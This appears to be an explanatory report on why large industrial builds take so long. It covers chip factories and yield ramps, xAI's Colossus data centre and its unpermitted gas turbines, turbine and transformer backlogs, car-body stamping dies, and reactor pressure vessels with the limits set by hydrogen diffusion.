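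Even so, the regional averages put an upper limit on the minimum build time. Companies in Japan built and opened chip factories in 19 months on average, so it can't be physically necessary to spend longer than that on the typical factory in the sample. An advanced factory has more machines and more process steps, so its minimum may be longer.

### Rapidus in Hokkaido

Rapidus is one of the fastest recent builders of an advanced factory. Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025) lists the dates. The company broke ground in Hokkaido in September 2023 and received its first EUV machine 15 months later. It made a first test exposure in April 2025, started its first batch of wafers on 16 June and had working 2 nm transistors by 10 July, 22 months after breaking ground.

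The last step took only 24 days because transistors sit at the bottom of the chip, and engineers can measure them without most of the wiring above. The first Arizona factory had been under construction for 20 months when its first machines arrived. Rapidus therefore built faster and got output from its machines much faster, although it needed only enough machines for a test line.

Rapidus's lead is smaller over the whole project. It plans mass production for 2027, at least 40 months after it broke ground, while TSMC took 42 to 44 months in Arizona. Rapidus also has to develop its process, with help from IBM, whereas TSMC brought a finished process from Taiwan. By the time Rapidus had its transistors, the building no longer held it back, but it still had to get whole circuits to work. A year later it was reportedly struggling with its memory cells.

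### The yield ramp

A line that can make a working chip may still produce mostly faulty ones. Yield is the share of chips that work, and the yield ramp is the period in which a new line learns to raise it. A simple model assumes that fatal faults fall on the wafer at random:

Y = e^(−A × D)

Here Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal faults per square centimetre. The table compares a small chip with one of 8 cm², close to the largest that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure.

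| Faults per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² | Yield, 8 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 14% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 37% |

Large AI processors need a manufacturing process with far fewer defects than small chips do. Designers reduce this need by including spare circuits, so that a processor with one or two faults can still be sold.

To reduce faults, engineers make wafers, test them, trace the faults to a cause, change the process and make more wafers. Suppose a wafer takes 120 days to get through the factory, the analysis takes 30 days, and each round halves the number of faults. Going from the top row of the table to the bottom one would take three rounds, or 450 days. If the analysis took no time, the three rounds would still take 360 days. If wafers came out in 50 days, as Rapidus promises, and the analysis still took 30, they would take 240 days.

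Better analysis helps more than faster analysis in this example. If engineers found the causes of three quarters of the faults in each round instead of half, two rounds would be more than enough, and the ramp would take 300 days even with the slow analysis.

Real factories start new wafers every day without waiting for the previous round to finish. They also inspect wafers between steps and run short experiments on a few steps at a time, so engineers often learn about a problem within days. But some faults come from an interaction between distant steps and show up only when someone tests the finished chip. The time a wafer spends in the factory limits how quickly engineers can learn about those faults.

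Much of the learning takes place before a factory opens. TSMC's next major process, A14, is due to enter volume production in 2028, but in July 2026 the company reported that close to 90% of its large memory test chips already worked. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told investors that developing such a process, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". He was partly answering questions about competitors, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the company's own schedules are consistent with his claim.

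### Copying a known process

Once a process works, TSMC can install it in several places at the same time. Its 2 nm process entered volume production in Taiwan in the last quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC was ramping it up in three factory buildings, two in Hsinchu and one in Kaohsiung, and planned to have five running within the first year. Ramping up a new process in even three buildings at once is highly unusual.

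TSMC expected this to give it 45% more capacity in the first year than it had with the first version of its 3 nm process. It also claimed that yield was improving faster than it had at 3 nm, and that moving the process from one factory to another took 20% less time. It didn't disclose how long a transfer takes, so the number of months saved is unknown. The 2 nm process brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third.

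Each building needs its own installation and qualification, so having five doesn't make any one of them ready sooner. But five buildings produce more wafers in the same few months, so rare faults show up earlier, and engineers can apply a correction found in one building directly to the others. This only works if the buildings use the same settings on the same kinds of machine, so TSMC controls its large sites through a common system.

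Because companies can build several factories at once, the industry can add capacity much faster than the lead time of a single factory might suggest. TSMC built or converted nine factory phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. Money, skilled workers and the number of machines that suppliers can deliver limit how many projects can run in parallel.

### How much AI could add

One sceptical estimate is that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do all the chip industry's computer-based office work at ten times human speed, capacity for advanced chips would grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year over the next two to three years, rather than about 14%. The growth rate would be 20–30% higher, but output after three years would be only 8% to 11% higher than without AGI.

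ASML depends on suppliers of precision parts who can't expand quickly, and each of its machines needs months of assembly and testing. Process steps interact in ways that nobody can fully simulate, so engineers have to run real wafers to find the faults. Humanoid robots would not help much, because machines already move the wafers in an advanced factory, and a company can train new technicians in a few weeks to two years.

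The argument gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The quarterly figure is far too high, since ASML reported selling 44 in the whole of 2024. Correcting it strengthens the sceptical case, because it means the supply of machines is even tighter.

The growth figures are less convincing. TSMC expects its combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity to grow by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, and its 2 nm capacity by 70% a year through 2028. These rates don't carry over to the whole industry, because TSMC is only one company and a new process starts from a small base. But ordinary demand and money were enough to more than double the number of factory phases TSMC builds in a year, so it would be surprising if a vast increase in engineering effort could add no more than four percentage points to growth. The estimate of 20–30% is also a judgement from experience,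 not a calculation from the individual bottlenecks.

Existing factories can also be made to produce more. TSMC is converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm, which is fairly cheap because the newer process reuses 85% to 90% of the machines. The company says AI has cut the time needed to check new machines and bring them into volume production by more than 20%. Better chip designs also help. OpenAI's models reduced the area of Jalapeño's main calculating circuits by 10% to 13%, which is about as large as the total gain in output after three years under the sceptical estimate.

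The sceptical case is strongest over the next two to three years, the period it covers, because factories already under construction and machines already on order will determine most of the output. Over ten years, AI could affect how many factories companies start, how quickly ASML's suppliers expand and how many rounds a yield ramp needs. TSMC's possible factory in Texas, which would open in 2031, is so far only an application for tax relief, so nearly all of its schedule could still change.

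## xAI's Colossus data centre and the wait for power equipment

AI chips need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in 2025 that a large data centre typically takes one to two years to build. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built one called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days.

xAI worked fast, but it also started with a building, chips and generators that other companies had already made. Builders of larger sites can't count on finding these ready. By late 2026, some buyers of new gas turbines faced waits of more than five years.

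### How xAI finished in 122 days

On 2 September 2024 Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online in 122 days "from start to finish". That puts the start in early May, but according to Fortune (2024) xAI selected its Memphis site only in June. Either the 122 days include some work done before xAI chose Memphis, or xAI chose the site earlier than Fortune reported.

Builders had quoted Musk 18 to 24 months, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. xAI instead took over a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had closed in 2020.

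| Wait | What xAI did | Who had spent the time |
|---|---|---|
| Constructing a building | Took over an empty factory | Electrolux, which opened it in 2012 |
| Developing the chips | Bought an existing product | Nvidia and TSMC |
| Assembling the computers | Took delivery of finished racks | Suppliers, partly during the 122 days |
| Connecting to the grid | Ran gas turbines on site | The turbines' manufacturers |
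| Getting an air permit | Applied after the turbines were running | No one |

Supermicro, one of the two main computer suppliers, assembles its racks in San Jose so that customers can "plug and play", in the words of its chief executive, Charles Liang (Fortune, 2025). Its staff could assemble the racks while other crews converted the factory in Memphis. Installing the chips took 19 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*.

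Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, so xAI needed 5% to 10% of a year's output. A purchase of that size usually takes about half a year, which is longer than the 122-day project. xAI therefore probably ordered the chips before the project began, or got priority over other customers, who would then have waited longer.

Electricity was harder to find. The factory came with a supply of 15 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI estimates that Colossus needed around 300 MW after xAI doubled its size, so the first half probably needed about 150 MW. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's public power company, approved a supply of more than 100 MW, but xAI didn't wait for it. By late August the company had installed nearly 20 gas turbines with about 100 MW of combined capacity, according to the *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), which campaigners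 sent to the county health department. Unless the grid was already supplying more than the original 15 MW, xAI couldn't have run all 100,000 chips at full power on day 122.

The 122-day figure comes from the companies. Kennedy toured the finished site and repeats the figure in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, but Supermicro sponsored the article. xAI also said it doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*.

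### The dispute over turbine permits

xAI eventually ran as many as 35 turbines in Memphis, and first applied for permits about six months after it began operating them, according to E&E News' *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. Local officials said that an exemption allowed the turbines to run for up to 364 days without a permit. Patrick Anderson, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, replied that no such exemption exists for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported.

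The county granted a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). xAI cited the health department's finding that the project would not contribute to a breach of national air quality standards, the Memphis Flyer reported. The campaigners' letter had estimated that the turbines on site in August 2024 could emit about 130 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, enough to make them the county's ninth-largest source.

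The county took about six months to review the application. If xAI had applied in early May 2024 and the review had taken as long, the permit would have arrived in early November, two months after Colossus started. Installing the turbines would then have taken more time. Running them without a permit therefore probably saved xAI a few months, while people living nearby were exposed to the emissions.

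xAI used the same method on a larger scale at Colossus 2, which went into operation in January 2026. Its turbines stand across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI installed at least 27 of them, with a combined capacity of 495 MW, without the required permits. Mississippi's environmental agency had regarded them as mobile and temporary because they stayed on trailers. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge rejected that argument and let the case proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She has not yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law. A month later the federal government asked to appeal against her refusal to dismiss the case, as Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, reported.

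TVA had connected Colossus 2 to the grid by 1 December 2026, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026). The turbines therefore let xAI open the site about ten months before it had a grid connection. xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, has reportedly agreed to remove 69 turbines over a year and is replacing them with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) power plant.

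### Weeks of assembly and years in the order book

In a gas turbine, hot gas from burning fuel drives rows of blades, which turn a generator. In March 2026 Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) estimated the wait from order to delivery at more than five years for a large turbine and 18 to 36 months for a smaller one. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Seeks Input on Gas Turbine Manufacturing to Increase Domestic Energy Production* gives a maximum wait of seven years.

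Assembling a turbine takes only a tiny part of that time. At GE Vernova's factory in Greenville, South Carolina, workers drill, align and bolt the casing in about five days, then load the rotor and other internal parts in seven to 14 days, according to Turbomachinery International's *Turbo Tour* (2024). A batch of blades takes 60 to 90 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX starts in-house turbine blade manufacturing to boost gas-powered generator output*.

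| Part of a five-year wait | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Making a batch of blades | 60–90 |
| Final assembly | 2–3 |
| Waiting in the order book (the remainder) | about 170–200 |
| Total | 260 |

This breakdown is rough. The blade figure is for jet engines and may include some queueing at the foundry, and other parts, such as the rotor, could take longer than the blades. But a separate estimate gives a similar result. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time at about two years in 2021 and almost five years in 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. If manufacturers could deliver in two years in 2021, about three of the five years are extra waiting.

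GE Vernova had a gas turbine backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Nine months earlier, it had 62 GW under contract (GE Vernova, 2025). In early 2025 its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said it was investing to build about 20 GW a year and didn't expect to go beyond that (Nieboer, *Gas Turbines Are Getting Hard to Find*). At that rate, 116 GW would take 5.8 years to build, or less if the company has since raised its target.

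In the quarter it reported in July, GE Vernova shipped 3 GW of turbines and signed contracts for 20 GW, according to Jaffe (2026). Those contracts would fill a year of production at the planned rate. If the company fills orders in the sequence they were signed, a customer that signed at the end of the quarter will get its turbine about a year later than one that signed at the beginning.

Kingman's approximation describes a queue at a very busy machine that can still keep up with demand, but turbine makers are falling behind. Their queue will keep growing until orders fall or output rises. Customers worldwide ordered 100.3 GW in 2025, up from 58.2 GW in 2024. Noble notes that some of these orders are for contingency planning, so part of the queue could disappear if buyers cancel.

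Customers also need time after delivery. Strazik gave the example of a power plant due to open in 2031 or 2032, which would need its turbine shipped in 2029.

### Why manufacturers add capacity slowly

Demand for turbines can disappear within a year, leaving manufacturers with factories that can last for decades. GE has made turbines in Greenville since the late 1960s and had expanded the plant to 1.5 million square feet by 2015. According to GE, demand for new turbines dried up in 2017. The boom during the dot-com bubble had also ended with too many factories.

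Manufacturers have reason to fear that this could happen again. Their shares fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that it claimed used 40% less energy per task. pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026) reports that the three largest makers have since raised output at existing plants but remain cautious about new production lines. Siemens Energy, for example, has moved to round-the-clock shifts. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, however, plans to double its capacity through 2028, according to Electrical Contractor.

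Turbine makers also profit from the shortage. Strazik told investors that GE Vernova was raising prices because it had fewer and fewer production slots left. The company expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50% higher than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi have taken 90% of orders for heavy-duty turbines over the past decade, so a manufacturer that expands slowly loses fewer customers than it would in a crowded market.

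A new factory would still need turbine blades. The blades in the hottest part of an advanced turbine are single crystals of a nickel alloy, because metal tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between crystals. To make one, a foundry lets the molten metal solidify slowly from one end of the mould. With more furnaces, the foundry can make more blades at once, but each blade takes just as long to solidify.

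Rotor forgings are the other main bottleneck, according to EPRI experts interviewed for POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*. Few companies can make such large forgings, and many of them already supply several turbine makers, so signing up another supplier may not add much capacity. A new supplier also has to show that its parts are good enough, and rushing these checks is risky because some defects appear only after a turbine is in service.

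SpaceX plans to cast its own turbine blades at a foundry in Bastrop, Texas, which Musk claims could bring turbines into service up to 18 months sooner. Specialist foundries have no free capacity until 2029 or 2030, according to Outlook Business' *Spacex To Set Up Turbine Blade Foundry In Texas*, so SpaceX could plausibly save that much time by avoiding their queue. It already has experience with the same alloys, which it uses in its rocket engine pumps. But it hasn't published a completion date for the foundry, and having blades sooner won't help if the rotors are late.

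Wood Mackenzie expects lead times to start falling by 2027 as new capacity opens. Orders in 2026 make that forecast look optimistic for large turbines, at least at GE Vernova, which expects to have 130 GW or more under contract by the end of the year.

### Transformers and grid connections

A site that gets its turbines on time still needs transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that control and protect the supply. Noble warns that transformers already have long lead times. Manufacturers build large ones to order. Skilled workers wind the copper coils and fit them around a core of special steel, then dry the insulation thoroughly before filling the transformer with oil. More factories would shorten the queue, but they wouldn't reduce the time each transformer needs to dry.

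The transformer maker Prolec has put about $300 million into expanding its factories in the United States and Mexico. Spending was due to peak in 2026 to support sales in 2028, according to Statementdog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). Customers may therefore wait about two years for the extra transformers, even after a company has decided to expand.

The wait for a grid connection can be longer still. The International Energy Agency puts it at about seven years for a 100 MW connection in Northern Virginia, according to Soha's Vietnamese news report *Cái khó ló cái khôn*. Northern Virginia is an extreme case because it is the main centre of the American data centre industry, but long waits occur elsewhere too. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew as the main customer of a planned data centre in Loughton, England, after the local electricity company said it couldn't supply enough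 power before the 2030s.

A connection takes this long because engineers have to study how the new load would affect the network, and the grid company may then need land, permits and new lines. Projects also wait for their turn to be studied and for the same scarce transformers. Faster analysis could shorten the studies, but any new lines would still have to be built.

### Ways round the queue

Data centre companies have tried several substitutes for large turbines and grid connections.

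| Substitute | Time needed | Alternative | Approximate saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | 18–36 months | Large turbine, over 5 years | 2 to 3½ years |
| Refurbished jet engines | Up to 24 months until the data centre runs | Grid in Northern Virginia, 7 years | 5 years |
| Temporary turbines at Colossus 2 | In use by January 2026 | Grid connection by December 2026 | 10 months |

The two-year figure comes from Audun Martinsen, an analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy. The engineering firm ProEnergy rebuilds engines from retired passenger aircraft as generators of up to 50 MW each, and xAI has installed eight of them in Mississippi. They burn fuel less efficiently than a modern power plant, and xAI's permit allows them to emit 25% more volatile organic compounds than the usual limit.

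Substitutes soon develop queues too as they become popular. People interviewed by POWER report record orders in 2025 for turbines under 20 MW. New turbines derived from jet engines are also in short supply, because their makers compete with airlines for parts and factory space. Piston engines are becoming more popular.

Solar panels with batteries avoid the turbine queue, but pv magazine cautions that they aren't a straightforward swap for customers who need constant power. Batteries may also help a data centre connect to the grid sooner. Grid companies have to plan for the few hours when demand is highest, and a data centre that can run on batteries or cut its consumption in those hours may not have to wait for all the new lines. Colossus 2 has large batteries on site. TVA credited the project with keeping the grid reliable but didn't say whether the batteries had brought the connection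 forward.

Manufacturers have delivered large turbines without rotors or blades and installed those parts later on site. This lets construction of the plant continue around the turbine while the missing parts are still being made.

### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI tried to estimate how lead times grow with the computing power an AI company wants, and listed the main constraint at each level of investment.

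| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

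From the first row to the last, investment grows about ten-thousandfold and the lead time rises by four to five years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's computing equipment would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030 if it kept growing at its recent rate of 2.2 times a year. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A long lead time doesn't by itself slow growth, because a company can build several data centres at once, as TSMC does with its factories. But growth slows if investors wait to see what one data centre earns before paying for a larger one. Epoch AI expects them to wait because the sums are huge and the returns uncertain. Each increase in scale then has to wait for the previous one's results, and the delays add up.

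Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in the estimate. With better benchmarks, investors might learn enough to commit money before a new model earns anything. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and governments could speed up construction. Robots and AI might shorten the lead time further, though Epoch AI calls this very speculative. It also suggests that each tenfold increase might add only four months instead of eight, although its headline figure is a year, which fits the table better. The slowdown would apply mainly to a company's total computing power, because the company could still use a larger share of it to train a single model.

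The power plant row now looks too optimistic for anyone who needs a new large turbine. Epoch AI allowed two to three years for the whole plant, but the turbine alone now takes more than five. Colossus took a third of a year instead of one to two years, but few builders can find an empty factory and enough spare generators. According to Electrical Contractor, Bloomberg found in April 2026 that between a third and a half of the US data centres planned for that year would probably be late or never built. Only 5 GW of the planned 12 to 16 GW was under construction, partly because of the turbine shortage. This supports Epoch AI's view that building becomes harder at larger scales, though some of those projects may never have been realistic.

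Investors have committed money sooner than Epoch AI assumed. xAI was installing turbines for Colossus 2 in August 2025, less than a year after it switched on the first Colossus, and customers are already reserving turbines for 2031. If investors keep committing money that far ahead, the turbine queue will delay individual projects, but total computing power could grow faster than Epoch AI's estimate implies.

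## Car-body dies and reactor forgings

Gas turbine makers have to wait for blades and rotor forgings, and other heavy metal parts are just as slow to arrive. So is tooling, which means the dies, moulds and fixtures that factories need to make metal parts in quantity. A die presses sheet metal into shape, a mould shapes molten metal or plastic, and a fixture holds a part in place while a machine cuts or welds it. A press can stamp a car panel in seconds, but the carmaker first has to wait months for the dies.

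### Making a set of stamping dies

The front wing of a car starts as a flat sheet of metal. One die draws it into its rough shape, and others trim the edges, fold the flanges and punch the holes. According to Abis Mould's *How Much Does A Metal Stamping Die Cost?*, each die weighs 20 to 30 tons and a full set costs $500,000 to $1 million.

Engineers first divide the panel's shape among the dies. A workshop then cuts a full-size foam pattern for each die. A foundry packs sand around the pattern and pours in molten iron, which burns away the foam and takes its place. The casting has to cool for days before a milling machine can cut its working surfaces. Toolmakers then polish the die by hand and test it in a press.

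Abis Mould, which sells these dies, estimates that each one takes hundreds of hours to machine and weeks to polish. A 300-hour job takes less than two weeks on a machine that runs day and night, but more than seven weeks on one that runs 40 hours a week. Polishing is slow because paint doesn't hide small marks on an outer panel.

Keats' *what are the typical lead times for receiving custom metal stamping parts* gives a total lead time of 8 to 24 weeks for smaller stamping tools at one American manufacturer. The firm says the time depends partly on how many other tools are in its workshop and how often the customer changes the design. Dies for a car body are much larger and probably take longer.

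### Why tryout is a loop

Sheet metal springs back a little when the press opens, so toolmakers make the die bend it past the intended shape. They can't know exactly how far past until they have pressed and measured a panel. They then correct the die and press another.

As an invented example, suppose springback leaves the edge of a panel 8 mm out of place and the tolerance is 0.5 mm. If each correction to the die takes three weeks and removes half of the remaining error, tryout takes four corrections, or 12 weeks. If engineers use a simulation to allow for three quarters of the springback before anyone cuts the die, the first panel is only 2 mm out, and tryout takes two corrections, or six weeks.

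Simulation predicts well where a sheet will tear or wrinkle, so toolmakers now find fewer of these faults in the press. Springback is harder to predict because it depends on the sheet's strength and thickness and on friction, which all vary from coil to coil.

A real panel also has many features that must all be right at once. Hammett, Geddes and colleagues, who studied die rework with Ford and General Motors, report that tryout of medium to complex parts often involves excessive rounds of rework. One reason is that toolmakers struggle to find a die change that corrects every faulty feature without disturbing the rest of the panel. Another is that companies apply their rules for approving parts inconsistently. Better simulation could help with the technical problem, but carmakers could reduce the inconsistency just by agreeing on which errors matter.

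Some delays come from decisions made before any metal is cut. The trade magazine The Fabricator describes a typical case in which a customer insists on forming a part in six steps, with tighter curves than the die shop recommends. The customer accepts that this won't work only after engineering has used 65% of the time for designing and building the die, and the finished part is six weeks late.

### Shortcuts for carmakers

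Carmakers can get early parts from "soft" tools, which are made of cheaper, softer materials and wear out quickly. AK Stamping's *State Of The Art Processes* gives a typical lead time of three to five days for its simplest prototype tools, which last about 1,000 strokes and make much simpler parts than a car wing. Abis Mould prices soft tools for a wing at $80,000 to $150,000 and expects them to last 5,000 to 15,000 parts at best. A factory building 500 cars a day would wear them out in 10 to 30 days. Soft tools let engineers start crash tests and trial assembly sooner, but the factory still needs the hard dies for mass production.

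Foundries can also print a sand mould directly from a design file, without making a pattern. This can remove only a small part of the total lead time, because cutting a foam pattern is already fairly quick. The iron still has to cool, and the die still needs machining and tryout.

A riskier shortcut is to cast and machine the die before the design is final. If a carmaker starts four weeks early and a late change would add six weeks of rework, the early start saves time on average as long as the chance of such a change is below two in three. However, the carmaker may have to scrap an expensive casting. Toolmakers can reduce that risk by leaving extra metal in the areas most likely to change.

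Software can help too. The Fabricator's *accelerating diemaking* reports that many designers find a full three-dimensional model slower to draw but expect it to save rework later.

Chinese carmakers have a reputation for bringing out new models much faster than Western carmakers. A carmaker can save months without making its dies any faster, by overlapping design with toolmaking, reusing parts from older models or tolerating more late corrections.

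### Making a reactor vessel

A reactor pressure vessel is the thick steel container around the core of most nuclear reactors. The vessel for the VVER-1200, a Russian design, is 13 metres high and weighs more than 330 tons, according to Rosatom's *Second Reactor Vessel Shipped to Belarus* (2016). Manufacturers make it from several rings and two domed ends.

To make a ring, a steelworks pours a large ingot and lets it solidify. A press squeezes the hot steel into shape, which also closes small cavities left by casting. Heat treatment gives the ring its strength and toughness, and workers machine it and check it for cracks with ultrasound. They then weld the rings together, line the inside with stainless steel and test the vessel with pressurized water.

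Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, has published times for some of this work.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Heating a 300 mm plate before pressing it into a vessel bottom | 6 hours |
| Welding two ring seams | 15 days |
| Quality checks | Almost a third of the total |
| Whole vessel, as stated in 2016 | 36 months |
| Whole vessel, as stated in 2024 | About 840 days (28 months) |

Rosatom's *Bottom for VVER-TOI Reactor Vessel* gives the heating time, and Rosatom's *One more reactor for Belarus* (2016) gives the welding time. Both are short compared with the total. Quality checks would take about a year of the 36 months. The plan for them has 315 control points. The customer and the regulators take part at 86 of these, so the manufacturer may also have to wait for inspectors.

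The 840 days come from Rosatom's *Best Products for Future Plant* (2024). If Rosatom counted the same steps both times, it shortened the job by almost a quarter in eight years without changing the type of vessel. But the newer figure may be more a target than a typical result. Work on the vessel for El Dabaa 1 in Egypt officially began in June 2022. In July 2024 a steelworks was still shipping steel for that vessel and other main components, so the vessel is very unlikely to have been finished within 840 days.

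Other manufacturers report similar or longer times. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which buys its forgings from other companies, aimed to cut the time for a reactor vessel from three years to two, according to World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants*. The French reactor company Framatome began making the first of two vessels for Hinkley Point C in England in 2017. It completed the second in November 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Reactor vessel completed for Hinkley Point C's second unit*.

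Labour alone doesn't explain these times. World Nuclear News' *First reactor vessel for Hinkley Point C completed* reports 80,000 engineering hours for the vessel. If that covers most of the work, it amounts to only about 16 people working full-time for three years.

### Few presses, and little reason to build more

The World Nuclear Association lists ten companies with very heavy forging capacity, in Japan, China, South Korea, France and Russia. The largest reactors ideally need a press of 14,000 to 15,000 tonnes and ingots of 500 to 600 tonnes. Only six companies in the association's figures clearly have both: Japan Steel Works, Doosan in South Korea, OMZ Izhora in Russia and three in China. Some figures are more than a decade old, and an Indian plant may now qualify.

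One large press commonly makes parts for about four vessels a year alongside its other work, so orders for a few extra reactors can create a queue.

Forging companies, like turbine makers, have reason to expand cautiously because orders can disappear quickly. Japan Steel Works tripled its capacity from four sets of vessel parts a year in 2007 to twelve by early 2011, at a planned cost of 80 billion yen, which shows that a company with enough orders can add a lot of capacity in about four years. But after the Fukushima accident that March, it expected orders to fill only 70% of the enlarged plant.

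With so few plants, a fault at one of them can affect a whole country. In 2015 the French regulator disclosed that the steel in parts of the Flamanville reactor vessel had an abnormal composition. Framatome's forge at Le Creusot stopped work that December. It did not receive approval to resume making forgings for French reactors until January 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome forge raises replacement parts production*.

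### How long hydrogen takes to leave thick steel

Heat treatment includes a wait that more workers or another press can't shorten. Molten steel picks up hydrogen from moisture in the air. Solid steel can hold less hydrogen as it cools, so the gas collects in tiny cavities, where its pressure can reach 860 megapascals, about 8,500 times atmospheric pressure. Manufacturers usually try to keep hydrogen below 1.5 parts per million, according to *Coupled hydrogen and phosphorous induced initiation of internal cracks* (Sezgin, Bosch and colleagues, 2019).

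One manufacturer had to scrap an 80-tonne steel shell, 200 mm thick. It had heated the shell for the standard time to drive out hydrogen, but too much remained. The shell then cooled slowly in the furnace by mistake instead of being quenched in water. Slow cooling let phosphorus collect in parts of the steel and weaken them, and hydrogen pressure cracked those parts. Ultrasound revealed the cracks only after a second heat treatment and final machining. Spending too little time on hydrogen removal can therefore cause a delay far longer than the time saved.

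Hydrogen escapes by diffusion, the random movement of its atoms through the steel. A rough formula for the time this takes is:

t ≈ L²/D

- t is the time needed for most of the hydrogen to escape.
- L is the distance from the middle of the steel to the nearest surface, which is half the thickness if both sides are open to the air.
- D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how easily hydrogen moves through the steel.

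The distance is squared because atoms move in random directions. An atom needs about four times as many steps to get twice as far from where it started.

*Characterization of Hydrogen Diffusion in Offshore Steel* (Rhode, Nietzke and colleagues, 2022) reports a measured hydrogen diffusion coefficient, D, of about 0.001 mm² per second in weld metal at 120 to 400 °C. For a wall 200 mm thick, the diffusion distance L is half the thickness, or 100 mm, so the diffusion time is t ≈ L²/D = 100²/0.001 = 10 million seconds, or about 116 days.

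| Thickness | L | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 25 mm | 7 days |
| 100 mm | 50 mm | 29 days |
| 200 mm | 100 mm | 116 days |
| 400 mm | 200 mm | 463 days |

Halving the thickness cuts the time to a quarter. The full diffusion equation for a flat plate gives similar results. A 200 mm plate would lose half of its hydrogen in about 23 days and 90% in about 98.

Reactor steel is a different material, and manufacturers usually heat it to higher temperatures, at which hydrogen moves faster. If D were ten times as large, the 200 mm wall would need about 12 days. At room temperature, where Rhode and colleagues measured values of D from 0.00001 to 0.0001 mm² per second, the wall would need between 3 and 32 years. Heating therefore shortens the wait, but there is a limit to how hot the furnace can usefully be, because at still higher temperatures the steel changes to a crystal structure through which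 hydrogen moves more slowly.

Heat spreads through steel thousands of times faster than hydrogen does, so Rosatom can heat a 300 mm plate in six hours, while removing hydrogen from a similar thickness takes weeks or months.

Even the slower estimate of 116 days is about a tenth of the 36 months for a whole vessel, and a company can treat several rings at once. Diffusion sets a minimum time for this step, but it accounts for little of the total lead time.

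### Ways round the thick forging

Steelmakers routinely remove most of the hydrogen before the steel solidifies. They use vacuum degassing, which lowers the pressure above the molten steel while it is stirred, so that hydrogen reaches the surface without diffusing through a thick solid. ABB's *Hydrogen control of large bottom-poured forging ingots at Ellwood Quality Steels* describes an American steelworks that consistently keeps hydrogen below 1.5 parts per million in large ingots. The paper describes removing hydrogen later by heating as "prohibitively long" for large forgings. However, the steelworks' ingots weigh up to 170 tonnes, far less than the largest reactor parts need. Very clean steel is also more prone to hydrogen cracks, because it has fewer places where the gas can collect harmlessly.

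Electron-beam welding shortens a different part of the job, because a beam in a vacuum melts the full thickness of the joint in one pass, whereas conventional welders build up a thick seam in many layers. Sheffield Forgemasters, a British company, used the method on a demonstration small-reactor vessel 3 metres across, with walls 200 mm thick. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the company completed four welds in less than 24 hours and found no defects. The company says such work typically takes a year.

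That comparison probably exaggerates the gain. At the speed Rosatom reported for conventional welding, four seams would take about a month, so the year presumably also includes preparation, heat treatment and inspection. Electron-beam welding needs some of those steps too. EPRI's *Advanced Manufacturing and Materials Qualification* estimates that electron-beam welding could cut welding time by 90%, which would reduce a month to three days.

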